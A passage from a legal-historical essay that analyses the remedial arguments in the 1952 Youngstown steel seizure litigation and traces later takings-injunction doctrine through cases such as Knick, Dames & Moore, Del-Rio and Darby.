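The Court of Appeals had to decide only whether Pine's injunctions should take effect before a higher court reviewed them. Edgerton and his colleagues relied on a 1942 Supreme Court decision under which an appeals court may prevent irreparable injury to the parties "or to the public" from premature enforcement of a ruling that may turn out to be wrong.

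The five judges thought Pine's ruling might be wrong. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), a case about steamboats that the army had taken during the Civil War, the Supreme Court had said that an emergency could justify taking private property. An officer who fully proved the emergency was not a trespasser, and the government had to pay. The judges also thought the seizure in *Pewee Coal* closely resembled the steel seizure. They held only that there was a serious question about whether Truman had the power he claimed.

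The five judges then applied the passage from *Yakus*. The defence officials were "emphatic" that steel production had to continue, while the companies "may suffer monetary loss", which the government had conceded it would pay for. The judges' point about steel was reasonable, but it addressed only part of the companies' case. They did not discuss the companies' main complaint, that a wage order would do lasting damage to their bargaining position. The day before publishing their reasons, the judges had refused to forbid such an order during the stay.

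Both sides took that dispute to the Supreme Court. Solicitor General Philip Perlman (1952), in *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondent*, reported that the union's president, Philip Murray, had ordered his members back to work that morning. He warned that any change in the stay "would probably result in a new crisis" and might interrupt production again.

In *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondents*, the companies' lawyers, Gall, Wilson, Day and colleagues (1952), replied that a freeze on the terms of employment would do the union very little harm. If the courts found the seizure invalid, the union could strike again and demand back pay. If they upheld it, the seizure would have been valid from the start, and Sawyer could grant the raise for the whole period. The union complained that under a freeze it would have no employer to bargain with. The companies answered that bargaining had resumed immediately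 after the seizure, and that the government had told the Court of Appeals that the seizure kept the mills running while bargaining continued. They added that the Court could write the right to bargain into its order if any doubt remained.

The Supreme Court's order of 3 May in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952) left Sawyer in possession of the steel mills but barred him from changing any term of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. Justices Burton and Frankfurter had voted against taking the case so early, but they joined this part of the order "in all particulars".

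Under the condition, the mills kept running, which protected the government, and Sawyer could not give the union an irreversible raise, which protected the companies. The condition also limited the damage from a mistaken ruling, since the workers could still get back pay if the seizure proved lawful. The officials' evidence about shells, turbines and bridges gave Sawyer a reason to raise wages only if one assumed that the men would otherwise stop work.

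The steelworkers kept working, so Perlman's prediction of a new crisis was wrong, at least for the month the order lasted. The *Brief for Petitioner* reports that the union promised to keep trying to maintain production, and that steelmaking appeared to be continuing without interruption.

The arrangement was harder on the union than on the companies or the government. The companies and the union had begun talks at the White House on 3 May, but the talks collapsed the next day. The companies had less reason to settle once Sawyer could not impose a raise, although they might have held out anyway. The workers were also waiting for a decision that everyone expected soon, and they might have been less patient through a trial and two appeals.

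### Frankfurter's reply

Frankfurter discussed the public interest in his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952), but Black did not in his opinion for the Court. Frankfurter was a promising judge for the government to persuade because he thought courts should consider a judge's power to grant the injunction before considering the President's power to seize the mills.

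He accepted the government's rule that a court should refuse an injunction if the plaintiff's right to it is "overborne by a commanding public interest against it". He declined to follow Pine's broader argument that industrial disruption is better than unchecked illegality, saying there was no need for "a large epigrammatic generalization".

Frankfurter objected to using the rule against a challenge to emergency powers. A President who claims such a power will presumably say that a great public interest requires it. Frankfurter wrote that refusing to examine the power because stopping the President would harm that interest "would in effect always preclude inquiry into challenged power".

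This was the best answer anyone in the case gave to the government's argument, because it holds even if the forecasts were accurate. "Always" is probably too strong, since a judge can disbelieve an official's evidence or find that the threatened harm is small. But in the steel case a judge had little basis for disbelief, because the companies had offered no contrary evidence and Lovett had kept the details secret.

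Frankfurter's reasoning also justifies examining the President's power more than it justifies ordering Sawyer out immediately. The companies had asked for both an injunction and a declaration that the seizure was illegal. The Court could have issued the declaration and delayed the injunction for a few weeks to give Congress time to act. Frankfurter did not discuss this option, but he may have had some sympathy for a temporary solution, since he left open whether a President could seize property for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved.

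### What the strikes did

The April walkout was too short to test most of the forecasts. The men left on 29 April and Murray ordered them back on 2 May. Several large companies at first refused to restart without assurances against further interruptions, but they were resuming full operations by 3 May. The government had been right, though, to expect a strike after an injunction. The union struck again on 2 June, the day the Supreme Court ruled.

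That strike lasted 53 days, until 24 July, three days short of the eight weeks in Fowler's affidavit. He seems to have been roughly right about output. At February's rate, losing 90 per cent of shipments for 53 days would have meant about 10.5 million fewer tons of finished steel. American mills made about 105 million tons of raw steel in 1951, 93 million in 1952 and 112 million in 1953. These annual totals are a crude check, because a ton of raw steel yields less than a ton of products and the mills could make up some of the loss later. But the fall of 12 million tons in 1952 is about what one would expect from a nearly complete shutdown of that length.

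The effect on weapons is harder to establish. In July the Army closed its largest shell factory for lack of steel, and Lovett said that no enemy bombing could have shut so many steel plants for so long. The factory's closure supports the warnings about ammunition production, but it does not show that soldiers in Korea ran short because of the strike. The government could partly protect military users by reserving steel for them. In April, Fowler's agency had restricted deliveries for consumer goods and export, and it lifted the restrictions after the seizure.

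There were also shortages before the strike. General James Van Fleet, who took command of the Eighth Army in Korea in April 1951, told Congress in 1953 that he had been short of ammunition throughout his time there. Other military leaders disputed how serious the problem was. If Van Fleet was right, the strike may have worsened the shortages but cannot have caused all of them.

The injunction was only one cause of the lost steel. The companies and the union both chose to hold out, and the Senate refused to let Truman seize the mills again. Congress asked him in June to use the Taft-Hartley Act, and he still did not. He had reasons to dislike that option, but it was lawful and available to him. A court should be cautious about refusing an injunction because of harm that the government could lawfully prevent. Otherwise the government would strengthen its case by leaving its other options unused.

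At the end of April, a judge could reasonably conclude from the affidavits that a long shutdown would be very harmful. That was a good reason to keep the mills running for a few weeks while the higher courts decided the case. He could not predict from the affidavits how long a strike would last, because that depended on choices that Truman, Congress, the companies and the union had not yet made. The affidavits also had no bearing on whether Sawyer was entitled to hold the mills, since Fowler's estimate of the lost tonnage would have been just as accurate if Congress had authorized the seizure.

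## Whether the courts had to decide the constitutional question

The government's last remedial argument was that Pine should have considered compensation, irreparable harm and the public interest first, and decided the constitutional question only if none of them justified refusing the injunctions.

The argument for avoiding the constitutional question could not win the case by itself. If the companies met the usual requirements for an injunction, Judge Pine had to decide the question, and if they did not, they lost regardless of this argument. It mattered because some of the requirements were in doubt, and the government wanted the courts to resolve that doubt in whatever way avoided the constitutional question. According to the *Brief for Petitioner*, the Supreme Court could rule on the President's powers only if the companies had clearly met those requirements.

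### The rule and the reasons for it

American courts try not to decide a constitutional question when they can decide the case on another ground, a practice called constitutional avoidance. The government based its version on *Alma Motor Co. v. Timken Co.* (1946), in which the Supreme Court said that a court should answer a non-constitutional question first if the answer would make a constitutional ruling unnecessary.

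The government added that the rule applied particularly to preliminary injunctions, and cited *Mayo v. Canning Co.* (1940). In that case a federal court had declared a Florida law on citrus prices unconstitutional when it only had to decide whether to suspend the law until trial. The Supreme Court said the lower court should have considered whether there were serious questions about the law and whether the canners would suffer irreparable harm before a final hearing.

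*Mayo* supports the government's criticism of Pine, who announced a "fixed conclusion" at the same early stage. But it does not show that he should have refused the injunctions. Under *Mayo*, a judge may grant a preliminary injunction because the legality of the challenged action is in serious doubt and harm is imminent, without deciding whether the action is lawful. The companies argued this as a fallback. Pine could have left the constitutional question open and still ordered Sawyer out of the mills, or at least ordered him not to change wages.

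The government relied on *Rescue Army v. Municipal Court* (1947) to explain the reasons for the rule. Los Angeles was prosecuting an officer of a religious charity under its rules on collecting donations, and he asked the courts to stop the trial, arguing that the rules violated his religious freedom. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question because the state courts had not made clear which rules applied to him or how they fitted together. In the passage the government quoted, the Court explained that a constitutional ruling affects people outside the case and is comparatively final. It said that judges owe some consideration to the other branches' views of their own authority, and must stay within the limits of judicial authority. It added that judicial power is largely negative, that courts have limited means of enforcing their orders, and that constitutional decisions are too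 important in the American system to be made needlessly.

Some of these reasons fitted the steel case well, since a ruling on Truman's power would affect later Presidents in emergencies nobody could foresee. The concern about enforcement was weaker because Truman had publicly promised to obey the Supreme Court's decision.

The concern about finality applied more to a ruling for the government than to one against it. Congress could still give the President permission if the Court held that he needed it, but might have trouble taking away a seizure power that the Court held was his own. At oral argument, Solicitor General Perlman first told Chief Justice Vinson that he did not concede Congress's power to end the seizure, but later said the government was not disputing it.

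Avoiding the constitutional question also did less harm to the charity's officer, because he could raise his objection again at his trial. A steel company in the Court of Claims would have argued that it was owed compensation, and the government had promised not to dispute Sawyer's authority in that court. Unless the Court of Claims raised the question itself, perhaps no court would ever have decided whether the seizure was lawful.

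### Whether an order against Sawyer was an order against Truman

The government also urged caution because Pine had issued "what is in effect a mandatory injunction to the President". It relied on *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), in which the Supreme Court refused to hear Mississippi's request to stop President Andrew Johnson from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts. Congress had passed these acts, which put most of the defeated South under military government, over Johnson's veto. The Court said it could not enforce an injunction if Johnson disobeyed it, and that if he obeyed, the House of Representatives might impeach him for failing to execute the law.

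Nobody had sued Truman, but the government suggested in a long footnote that the distinction between a President and a cabinet officer carrying out his express orders was artificial. Courts had developed it partly to get around the government's immunity from suit, and it would not help if a President ran the mills himself. The government argued only that the issue was "uncertain and delicate" enough to justify leaving the companies to seek damages, not that no court could enjoin Sawyer.

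The companies answered that courts regularly stopped officials from acting illegally, whoever had given the orders. In *Williams v. Fanning* (1947), the Supreme Court had let a plaintiff sue a local postmaster without also suing the Postmaster General, who had issued the order, because an injunction against the postmaster would give the plaintiff everything he needed. An injunction telling Sawyer to leave the mills would likewise require nothing of Truman. The companies also argued that stopping Sawyer from enforcing an invalid seizure order would no more enjoin the President than stopping an official from enforcing an invalid statute enjoins Congress.

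John W. Davis, a former Solicitor General who argued for the companies, cited *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's instructions also covered ships sailing from them. Captain Little seized a ship sailing from a French port, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that he owed its owner damages despite his instructions. The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that an officer shares the President's immunity when he follows the President's orders, although it did not involve an injunction.

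The companies had the stronger argument. Truman did not face Johnson's dilemma, because no act of Congress required him to keep the mills and nobody could have impeached him for returning them. The government's objection would also protect almost anything a cabinet officer did under an order signed by the President. Black did not discuss the objection in his opinion for the Court, but he affirmed an injunction against Sawyer.

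### The government's request for an immediate ruling

On 2 May the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case before the Court of Appeals had heard it. Perlman's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952) lists the President's power as the first question and whether Pine should have ruled on that power as the second. Perlman wrote that the uncertainty required "an immediate resolution in the public interest of the substantive issues". In the next paragraph he criticised Pine for deciding those issues when he could have avoided them.

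The companies pointed out the inconsistency, which was embarrassing for the government but did not defeat its argument. A party that has lost on a broad ground may want quick review and still ask the higher court to reverse on a narrow one. Perlman had written that the Court could set aside Pine's decision on any of his grounds. The rule of avoidance also protects the courts and the other branches, so one party's wish for a ruling does not release judges from it. The government's later brief admitted that it "would be desirous of an immediate decision" on the Constitution, but said that the Court's settled practice obliged it to discuss the remedies first.

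Perlman's reasons for urgency weakened the argument more. He reported that the union had called its strike fifteen minutes after Pine filed his decision, and that about 650,000 workers had walked out by midnight. He attributed this to Pine's view that the seizure was illegal, which implied that the workers were not government employees and could strike. He wrote that a stay could only be a "stop-gap" because everyone's rights would remain uncertain until the courts finally disposed of the case.

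If the Supreme Court had refused the injunctions only because the companies could sue for money, much of the legal uncertainty about the seizure would have remained. Sawyer would have kept the mills, but the workers still would not have known whether they lawfully worked for the government. The government evidently wanted a constitutional victory because it would bring certainty. If it could not win on the Constitution, it wanted a victory on remedies that would let it stay in possession.

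Perlman cited *Dakota Coal Co. v. Fraser* to the justices as a model of judicial restraint. During a 1919 coal strike in North Dakota, the governor had taken over the lignite mines, and Judge Amidon refused an injunction because granting one would have meant "defining the powers of the Chief Executive of an American commonwealth". But Amidon also noted that the state had waived its immunity and that the owner could recover the reasonable value of the use of its property, so he did not face the doubts about compensation that later arose in the steel case. He also said that he was unwilling to "strip the Governor of his power to protect society", which assumes that the governor had that power, so he did not really avoid the question. An appeals court later vacated the decision as moot because no live dispute remained.

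### Burton's memorandum

Justice Burton, joined by Justice Frankfurter, attached a short memorandum to the order of 3 May explaining why he had voted against taking the case so early. He thought that the Court of Appeals should consider the constitutional issue first, and that "the need for soundness in the result outweighs the need for speed". He wrote that little time would be lost, and that the companies, the union and the government could use the delay to reconsider their own positions and responsibilities.

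Burton assumed that the courts would decide the constitutional issue, not avoid it, and he wanted another court to help them decide it well. But delay could have prevented a decision on that issue. If the companies and the union had settled while the appeal was pending, the case might have become moot, as the North Dakota case had.

Refusing review had a drawback, because the Court of Appeals' stay left Sawyer free to raise wages. Burton noted that a refusal would spare the Supreme Court from considering the terms of that stay. But according to the transcript of the oral argument, Davis told the justices that Truman had announced on 3 May that he would impose new terms of employment if the companies and the union did not agree. The talks collapsed the next day. Without a condition from the Supreme Court, Sawyer could have granted the raise within days, while the Court of Appeals was still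 working on the case.

### What the justices asked about the remedies

Davis told the justices on 12 May that the remedial questions were minor only because the constitutional question overshadowed them. He could not see why Pine should have worked through them before considering whether Sawyer was a trespasser. Perlman spent nearly all of his two and a half hours on the emergency, the President's powers and the Taft-Hartley Act. He reached the remedies late and, as he admitted, treated them "very briefly". In his main argument he never asked the justices to avoid the constitutional question, and none of them asked why they should.

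The justices asked whether the government's other grounds were sound. When Perlman relied on *Pewee Coal*, Douglas said that nobody in that case had contested the authority to seize the mine. When he relied on *Hurley v. Kincaid*, Reed pointed out that a statute had authorized the flood works. Black asked whether he had to consider only the Constitution or also an act of Congress. Perlman said that the power came from the Constitution and that the two seizure statutes showed the companies had an adequate remedy. Douglas found it strange to rely on section 201 of the Defense Production Act when Truman's procedure was so different from the one in that section.

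Vinson, who would later vote for the government, asked the hardest questions about damages. He got Perlman to agree that Sawyer could change the management arrangements that day. He then asked how a court would measure the loss from a wage increase if the government also allowed some increase in prices. Perlman referred him to *Pewee Coal*, but Vinson, who had dissented in that case, replied that the Court had not decided the point. When Perlman tried to return to the Taft-Hartley Act, Vinson asked whether he wanted to pass over the question. Perlman said he did not, but answered only that courts would work out the damages in each case.

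In a later exchange about Taft-Hartley, Vinson asked what right the government had to keep operating the mills if it had no power to seize them. Perlman answered, "If there is no power to seize, we must stay out." Reed then asked why the government could not go ahead if a court set aside the preliminary injunction and left the mills in its hands. "We would go ahead," Perlman said. He accepted that an unlawful seizure had to end, but the government's avoidance argument would have let Sawyer keep running the mills without any court deciding whether the seizure was lawful.

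### How the justices reached the question

In part I of his opinion, Black considered whether the Court should make a final decision on the validity of Truman's order when the case had only reached the preliminary injunction stage. He wrote that the government wanted the courts to consider irreparable injury and the adequacy of damages first so that they could avoid the constitutional question. Black doubted that the companies could recover compensation and thought their losses would be hard to measure, so he agreed with Pine that there was no reason to delay. He found the constitutional question "ripe for determination on the record presented", meaning that the facts and arguments were developed enough for a decision.

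This was reasonable as far as the record was concerned, because nobody disputed what Truman had ordered, and a trial about the companies' injuries would have revealed nothing more about his power to order it. But the constitutional question could be ready for decision without the Court needing to decide it. Black addressed that need only in his remarks on compensation and damages. He did not answer the public-interest argument, which was another non-constitutional ground.

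Frankfurter did answer the government's argument for avoiding the constitutional question, and he took avoidance more seriously. He wrote that the Court must not decide a constitutional issue if it can, "as a matter of intellectual honesty", decide the case without doing so. He thought rulings on the powers of Congress and the President tend to make their quarrels worse. He agreed with the government that to begin with those powers was to start "at the wrong end", so he considered the injunction first.

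Frankfurter used the union's brief to address irreparable harm. The Steelworkers had described consequences of the seizure that nobody could translate into dollars and cents, and he thought the same considerations prevented the Court from treating the companies' losses as purely financial. After also rejecting the public-interest argument, he turned to the legality of the seizure "with the utmost unwillingness".

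Frankfurter's reasoning was better than Pine's because he did not have to assume that the seizure was illegal to justify deciding whether it was, or predict what the Court of Claims would do. He also kept his constitutional ruling narrow and declined to say what a President might do if Congress had passed no relevant legislation.

The other justices gave the remedial arguments little attention. Burton, who had wanted the Supreme Court to wait, now wrote that the validity of the order was "at issue and ripe for decision". Douglas discussed compensation only to explain why the President needed Congress's approval. Jackson and Clark wrote about the President's power and did not consider whether the companies should have sued for money instead. In his dissent, Vinson complained that Pine had ruled before the government had filed an answer and without hearing evidence, but he did not propose to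 reverse on that ground. He thought that the seizure was lawful and that the companies were therefore assured of compensation. No justice voted to leave the seizure in place without deciding whether it was lawful.

### Whether another ground was available

A court can avoid a constitutional question only if it can rest its decision on another ground without assuming an answer to that question. The adequacy of a compensation suit was a poor ground, because the companies' right to compensation probably depended on whether Sawyer had authority to seize the mills. The public interest could justify leaving him in control of them for a few weeks, but hardly for as long as the emergency lasted.

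The absence of irreparable injury was a much better ground for avoiding the constitutional question, and Holtzoff had relied on it before Sawyer announced that he would raise wages. If the government had promised to leave the terms of employment alone until the courts ruled, it might have kept this argument. By opposing even United States Steel's request for a wage freeze, it helped make the constitutional question unavoidable.

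The Supreme Court could have postponed the constitutional question by keeping its 3 May condition in force and sending the case back for trial. The companies asked for this as a last resort. But that would have avoided the question only if the government won on the evidence of injury or the dispute ended first. A quick settlement was unlikely.

Refusing the injunctions outright could also have helped a later President defend a seizure. In its petition the government listed earlier seizures, including twelve by President Franklin Roosevelt, and argued that past practice was "strong constitutional precedent". It suggested that courts had said little about the President's powers partly because they were reluctant to enter such a delicate field. If the Supreme Court had shown the same reluctance in 1952, a later President's lawyers could have cited the steel seizure as another precedent.

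## When courts now leave owners to compensation

The government lost the steel case, but its main remedial argument is now the ordinary rule for takings. An owner who can sue for compensation normally cannot get an injunction. Courts accept the companies' reply as an exception when officials take property without authority. They still disagree about what "authority" means, and the definition determines whether an owner can get money, an injunction or both.

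### The ordinary rule

The leading modern statement is in the Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), a dispute about a graveyard. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres near Scranton, where some of her neighbours' ancestors were allegedly buried. In 2012 her township required all cemeteries, including those on private land, to admit the public during the day. Under a 1985 precedent, she had to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court, and under a later decision, losing in state court would usually end her federal claim too. Five justices overruled the 1985 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a government violates the Fifth Amendment as soon as it takes property without paying, so Knick could go straight to federal court.

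Courts often stop constitutional violations, so this might have exposed many public projects to injunctions. Roberts wrote that it would not, because there is "no basis to enjoin the government's action effecting a taking" as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* describes this kind of assurance as a response to concerns the United States had raised.

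Roberts explained the rule by its history, relying partly on the legal scholar Robert Brauneis. Until the 1870s an owner usually sued the responsible official for trespass. The official answered that a statute authorized him, and the owner replied that the statute was unconstitutional because it did not provide for payment. An owner who won got damages for the past trespass and an injunction against further trespass, but he had no general way to make the government buy the land. State courts later began to allow compensation suits, and stopped granting injunctions because owners now had an adequate remedy at law. Congress opened the federal courts to such suits with the Tucker Act in 1887. Roberts conceded that the framers had not envisioned letting the government keep property while the owner sued for compensation.

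On this account, compensation replaced the injunction because it could serve the same purpose, so the reason for refusing an injunction disappears when an owner has no claim for compensation. The Supreme Court also quoted the rule as stated in the 1984 case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which bars an injunction only when the taking is "duly authorized by law" and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The steel companies argued that no law had authorized Sawyer to seize their mills.

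### Compensation after a presidential order

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court came closest to the arrangement Truman's lawyers had wanted. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran's atomic energy organization for about $3.4 million and had obtained attachments, court orders that held Iranian property in the United States to pay a future judgment. In January 1981 President Carter agreed that the United States would end such lawsuits, send the claims to an international tribunal and release the property in exchange for Iran's release of the American hostages in Tehran. The company asked a court to stop the government from carrying out the agreement.

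The justices refused, holding that a statute allowed the President to cancel the attachments and transfer the property. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but they found that Congress had long accepted that Presidents could settle claims against foreign governments.

The company also argued that suspending its claim would be a taking. The Court thought it too early to decide that question, but considered whether the company could sue for compensation ready to be decided. A statute kept claims arising from treaties out of the Court of Claims, but the government conceded at oral argument that the statute would not bar this one. The Court agreed and saw no jurisdictional obstacle to a suit.

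The Court left the company to seek compensation only after deciding that the President had acted lawfully. That order differs from the government's argument in the steel case, although the outcome resembles what its concession there was meant to achieve. The Court also reached its own conclusion about jurisdiction rather than simply relying on the government's word. Although the government had promised to transfer the assets by 19 July, the Court had time to decide the constitutional question, hearing argument on 24 June and ruling on 2 July.

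### The training camp in Honduras

In a case that began two years later, the owner said that nobody had authorized the taking. Temistocles Ramirez de Arellano, an American citizen, had spent more than 20 years turning jungle in northern Honduras into a 14,000-acre cattle ranch. According to his complaint, the Defense Department built a camp there in 1983 to train Salvadoran soldiers. Work crews bulldozed pasture and fences, stray bullets hit cattle, and the soldiers occupied more than half of the ranch. Ramirez sued the Secretaries of Defense and State for an injunction. The government answered that the camp was a Honduran project.

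The trial judge dismissed the suit because it raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the other branches. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the court that had stayed Pine's injunctions in 1952, rejected that reason but upheld the dismissal. Judge Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the foreign affairs context made an injunction inappropriate.

Scalia also took a broad view of when the government owes compensation. He called it "extreme" to say that the Tucker Act never covers acts beyond an official's statutory or constitutional authority. In his view, an official acting within the normal scope of his duties could make the government liable "unless Congress has expressed a positive intent to prevent the taking" or to exclude liability. Truman's lawyers had proposed much the same reading of *Hooe*, the basement case, also to show that an owner did not need an injunction.

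The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and reversed in *Ramirez De Arellano v. Weinberger* (1984). Judge Wilkey cited the steel decision as a leading precedent for Ramirez's claim that officials had taken his land without authority from Congress or the Constitution. He accepted that the government sometimes owes compensation for illegal acts, but did not think this justified dismissing the suit before the facts were established. Ramirez said he risked losing his land, his investment and even his life, and the majority thought the case for an injunction "might be quite powerful".

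Ramirez never got an injunction. In 1985 the Supreme Court set the ruling aside and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider in light of later events, including a statute that allowed spending on a training centre in Honduras under certain conditions. The United States and Honduras could not agree on how to meet the conditions, and by 27 November the American soldiers had left the ranch. In *Ramirez De Arellano v. Weinberger* (1986), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case, but on terms that let Ramirez sue again if the soldiers returned. The court quoted the cautionary footnote from *Hurley* that Truman's lawyers had also relied on.

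The 1984 ruling is therefore not binding, though judges still cite its reasoning. The case also shows that the exception may give owners little protection in practice, because the soldiers used the ranch for more than two years while the courts argued about whether they could hear Ramirez's case.

### Unlawful but authorized

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, later adopted Scalia's approach to compensation in a dispute about oil leases. In 1948 Congress had transferred the surface of some federal land in Utah to a trust for the Ute Indian Tribe but kept the minerals underneath. The government leased oil and gas rights there to Del-Rio Drilling Programs. In 1983 the tribe stopped granting access across the surface. Interior Department officials treated the tribe's consent as necessary, so the company had to stop work. It sued for $17 million, claiming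 that the officials had taken away a right of access that the leases gave it.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit. It held that an owner who claims compensation must concede that the government acted lawfully apart from not paying. That concession left Del-Rio with no claim, because if the officials had read the law correctly, the company never had a right of access for them to take.

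In *Del-Rio Drilling Programs Inc. v. United States* (1998), the Federal Circuit reversed. Judge Bryson distinguished unauthorized conduct from conduct that is merely unlawful. An official's conduct is unauthorized, for this purpose, if Congress has explicitly prohibited it or if it falls outside his normal duties. Otherwise, the government may owe compensation even if the official broke the law. Interpreting the mining statutes was part of the Interior officials' job, and nobody suggested they had acted in bad faith.

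Bryson added that a government that takes property illegally commits two separate wrongs, and that the owner may choose whether to demand payment or challenge the illegality. This makes the 1952 argument harder to revive, since it gives the choice to the owner and not to the government. But Bryson was deciding whether Del-Rio could ask for money, so he did not have to consider whether another court could refuse an injunction because the money was enough.

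### The eviction moratorium

The Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) took this reasoning much further. In September 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords nationwide from evicting certain tenants who had not paid their rent. The CDC said that evictions would spread COVID-19 by forcing people into crowded housing. It relied on a 1944 statute that lets it make regulations it considers necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. Congress extended the order for one month, and the CDC then extended it several more times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court allowed a judgment against the order to take effect, finding it "virtually certain" that the CDC had exceeded its powers.

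A group of landlords had meanwhile asked the Court of Federal Claims for compensation. The government, which had spent months defending the order as lawful, now argued that it owed nothing because the order had been unauthorized. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed by two votes to one.

Judge Prost assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory powers but held that its order was still authorized for the purposes of compensation. In her view, the test was whether the government is answerable for what its officials did. It usually is if they acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by carrying out a statute in good faith, and did not violate an explicit prohibition or another clear expression of Congress's intent. She found that the order met this test because the CDC's job was to control disease, other judges had found its reading of the statute reasonable,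 and Congress had extended the order instead of objecting to it.

Prost also thought the government's position was unfair. Under it, officials could occupy property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay by arguing that they should never have been there. The steel companies had feared this in 1952.

Judge Dyk dissented. He thought *Hooe* and later Supreme Court decisions required actual authority from a statute, and that an official who exceeds the statute he is acting under has none. He distinguished this from breaking some other law or making a mistake about who owns a piece of land. He answered the fairness point by saying these landlords could have asked for an injunction as soon as the order appeared. They never did, and waited almost a year before suing for money.

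Dyk's argument about the older cases was stronger. Prost pointed to features of each case that limited its reach, but *Hooe* required authority from Congress itself, and Dyk noted that the Supreme Court has never awarded compensation under a "normal scope of duties" test. Prost's rule produces better results, though, because an injunction does not compensate an owner for rent already lost and may take months to get.

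In June 2025, the full Federal Circuit refused the government's request to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), with three judges dissenting. Judge Chen agreed with Prost but thought that Dyk's reading was also reasonable and that only the Supreme Court could settle the question. In a new dissent, Dyk added a historical argument based on *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court held the King's messengers personally liable for searching a writer's house and taking his papers without legal authority. Dyk inferred that the framers would have expected an owner to sue the official, not the state. That history helps owners less now because, as Dyk noted, Congress has made federal employees immune from personal liability for torts within the scope of their employment.

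Chen did not get his answer. The Supreme Court docket for *United States v. Darby Development Company, Inc* (2025) shows that the government twice got more time to ask for review, with the final deadline on 3 November. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reported for a landlords' association that the deadline had passed without a petition. By the end of August 2026, five years after the moratorium ended, the case included 2,633 claims and the two sides were still negotiating the amount of a settlement, according to Multifamily Dive. Earlier complaints had asked for $26 billion, but one of the landlords' lawyers expected the government to pay about $1 billion.

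### A statute or inherent power

*Darby* would help a President who seized property under a statute he had honestly misread. Suppose Truman had relied on section 201 of the Defense Production Act, and his lawyers had believed in good faith that it let him take the mills without going to court first. Because that section empowered him to acquire property for national defence, the companies would have had a good claim for compensation even if a court later rejected the lawyers' reading. The companies could have answered that Congress had deliberately required condemnation in 1951, and a judge might treat that as a clear expression of its intent. But Truman's lawyers would not have had to argue against the ordinary test for compensation, as they did in the actual case.

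The actual steel seizure fits the test much less well. Sawyer was not carrying out an act of Congress, and Congress had refused in 1947 to create a general power of seizure. Prost had to explain why her court's predecessor had denied compensation in several earlier cases, two of which closely resemble the steel seizure. In one, the military had announced plans to expand a base after Congress had twice rejected the expansion. In the other, a statute let the government take oil leases only in a war or a national emergency, and there was neither.

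A government relying on inherent power could reply that Prost gave weight to the President's directive to the CDC and to the order's national importance. She described the order as a sustained effort "bearing hallmarks of official governmental action", which would also describe the seizure of most of the steel industry. But she mentioned these facts after finding that the CDC was carrying out a statute, and they cannot easily substitute for a statute. She also explained that the requirement of authority protects Congress's control over spending. Making the Treasury pay where officials were "clearly acting apart from Congress's will", she wrote, would interfere too much with that control. Justice Douglas had the same concern in 1952.

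Prost noted that the Supreme Court had not decided in the steel case whether the companies could recover compensation. Her opinion does not decide it either, but a judge applying her test to a President acting without statutory authority would have at least as much reason as Black had to doubt that the owners could recover.

Even where *Darby* guarantees compensation, that guarantee should not automatically defeat an injunction. When the Supreme Court ended the moratorium, it found that landlords faced irreparable harm partly because they were losing rent with "no guarantee of eventual recovery". A government lawyer could now cite *Darby* as that guarantee. But Prost gave "authorized" a special meaning, under which an official can be authorized without having any legal power to act. That meaning determines who pays for what has already happened, but it does not make the taking "duly authorized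 by law", the kind of taking that courts decline to stop. The moratorium shows that both remedies can operate together, since one group of landlords got the order set aside and another can claim for the losses the order caused while it was in force.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

An owner who comes within the exception must still satisfy the general test for an injunction, which is stricter than it was in 1952. Holtzoff and Pine could weigh the four parts of the test more or less as they liked. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that an injunction is in the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The steel companies' evidence about wages would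 probably meet that standard, but their evidence about trade secrets would not.

*Winter* arose from naval exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the Navy's sonar was injuring whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy had broken the law by not preparing a full study of the effects. A judge let the training continue but ordered the Navy to turn the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce its power in certain sea conditions. Senior officers swore that these restrictions would make it harder to train crews to find quiet submarines.

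The Supreme Court removed both restrictions. Roberts wrote that judges owe great deference to officers' professional judgment about the importance of a military interest, although such interests do not always prevail. He thought the balance here clearly favored the Navy. He did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, and said the same weighing would rule out a similar permanent injunction.

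Truman's lawyers had wanted the steel case decided the same way, on the public interest and without a ruling on legality. But the environmental groups in *Winter* did not claim that the Navy had no right to use sonar. If they had won, the Navy would have had to write a study and could then have carried on training. Roberts relied on this point in explaining why an order against the training went too far. The steel companies claimed that Sawyer had no right to be in the mills, so no paperwork could have met their objection. *Winter* also does not answer Frankfurter's objection to using the public interest against a challenge to emergency powers.

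The wording of the public-interest argument has become stronger over the years. In *Yakus* the Supreme Court said only that a judge "may" withhold relief for a time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Injunctions*, an archived guide to civil litigation, cites *Yakus* for the proposition that an injunction which would impair the public interest "should be denied".

### Grants, contracts and the Court of Federal Claims

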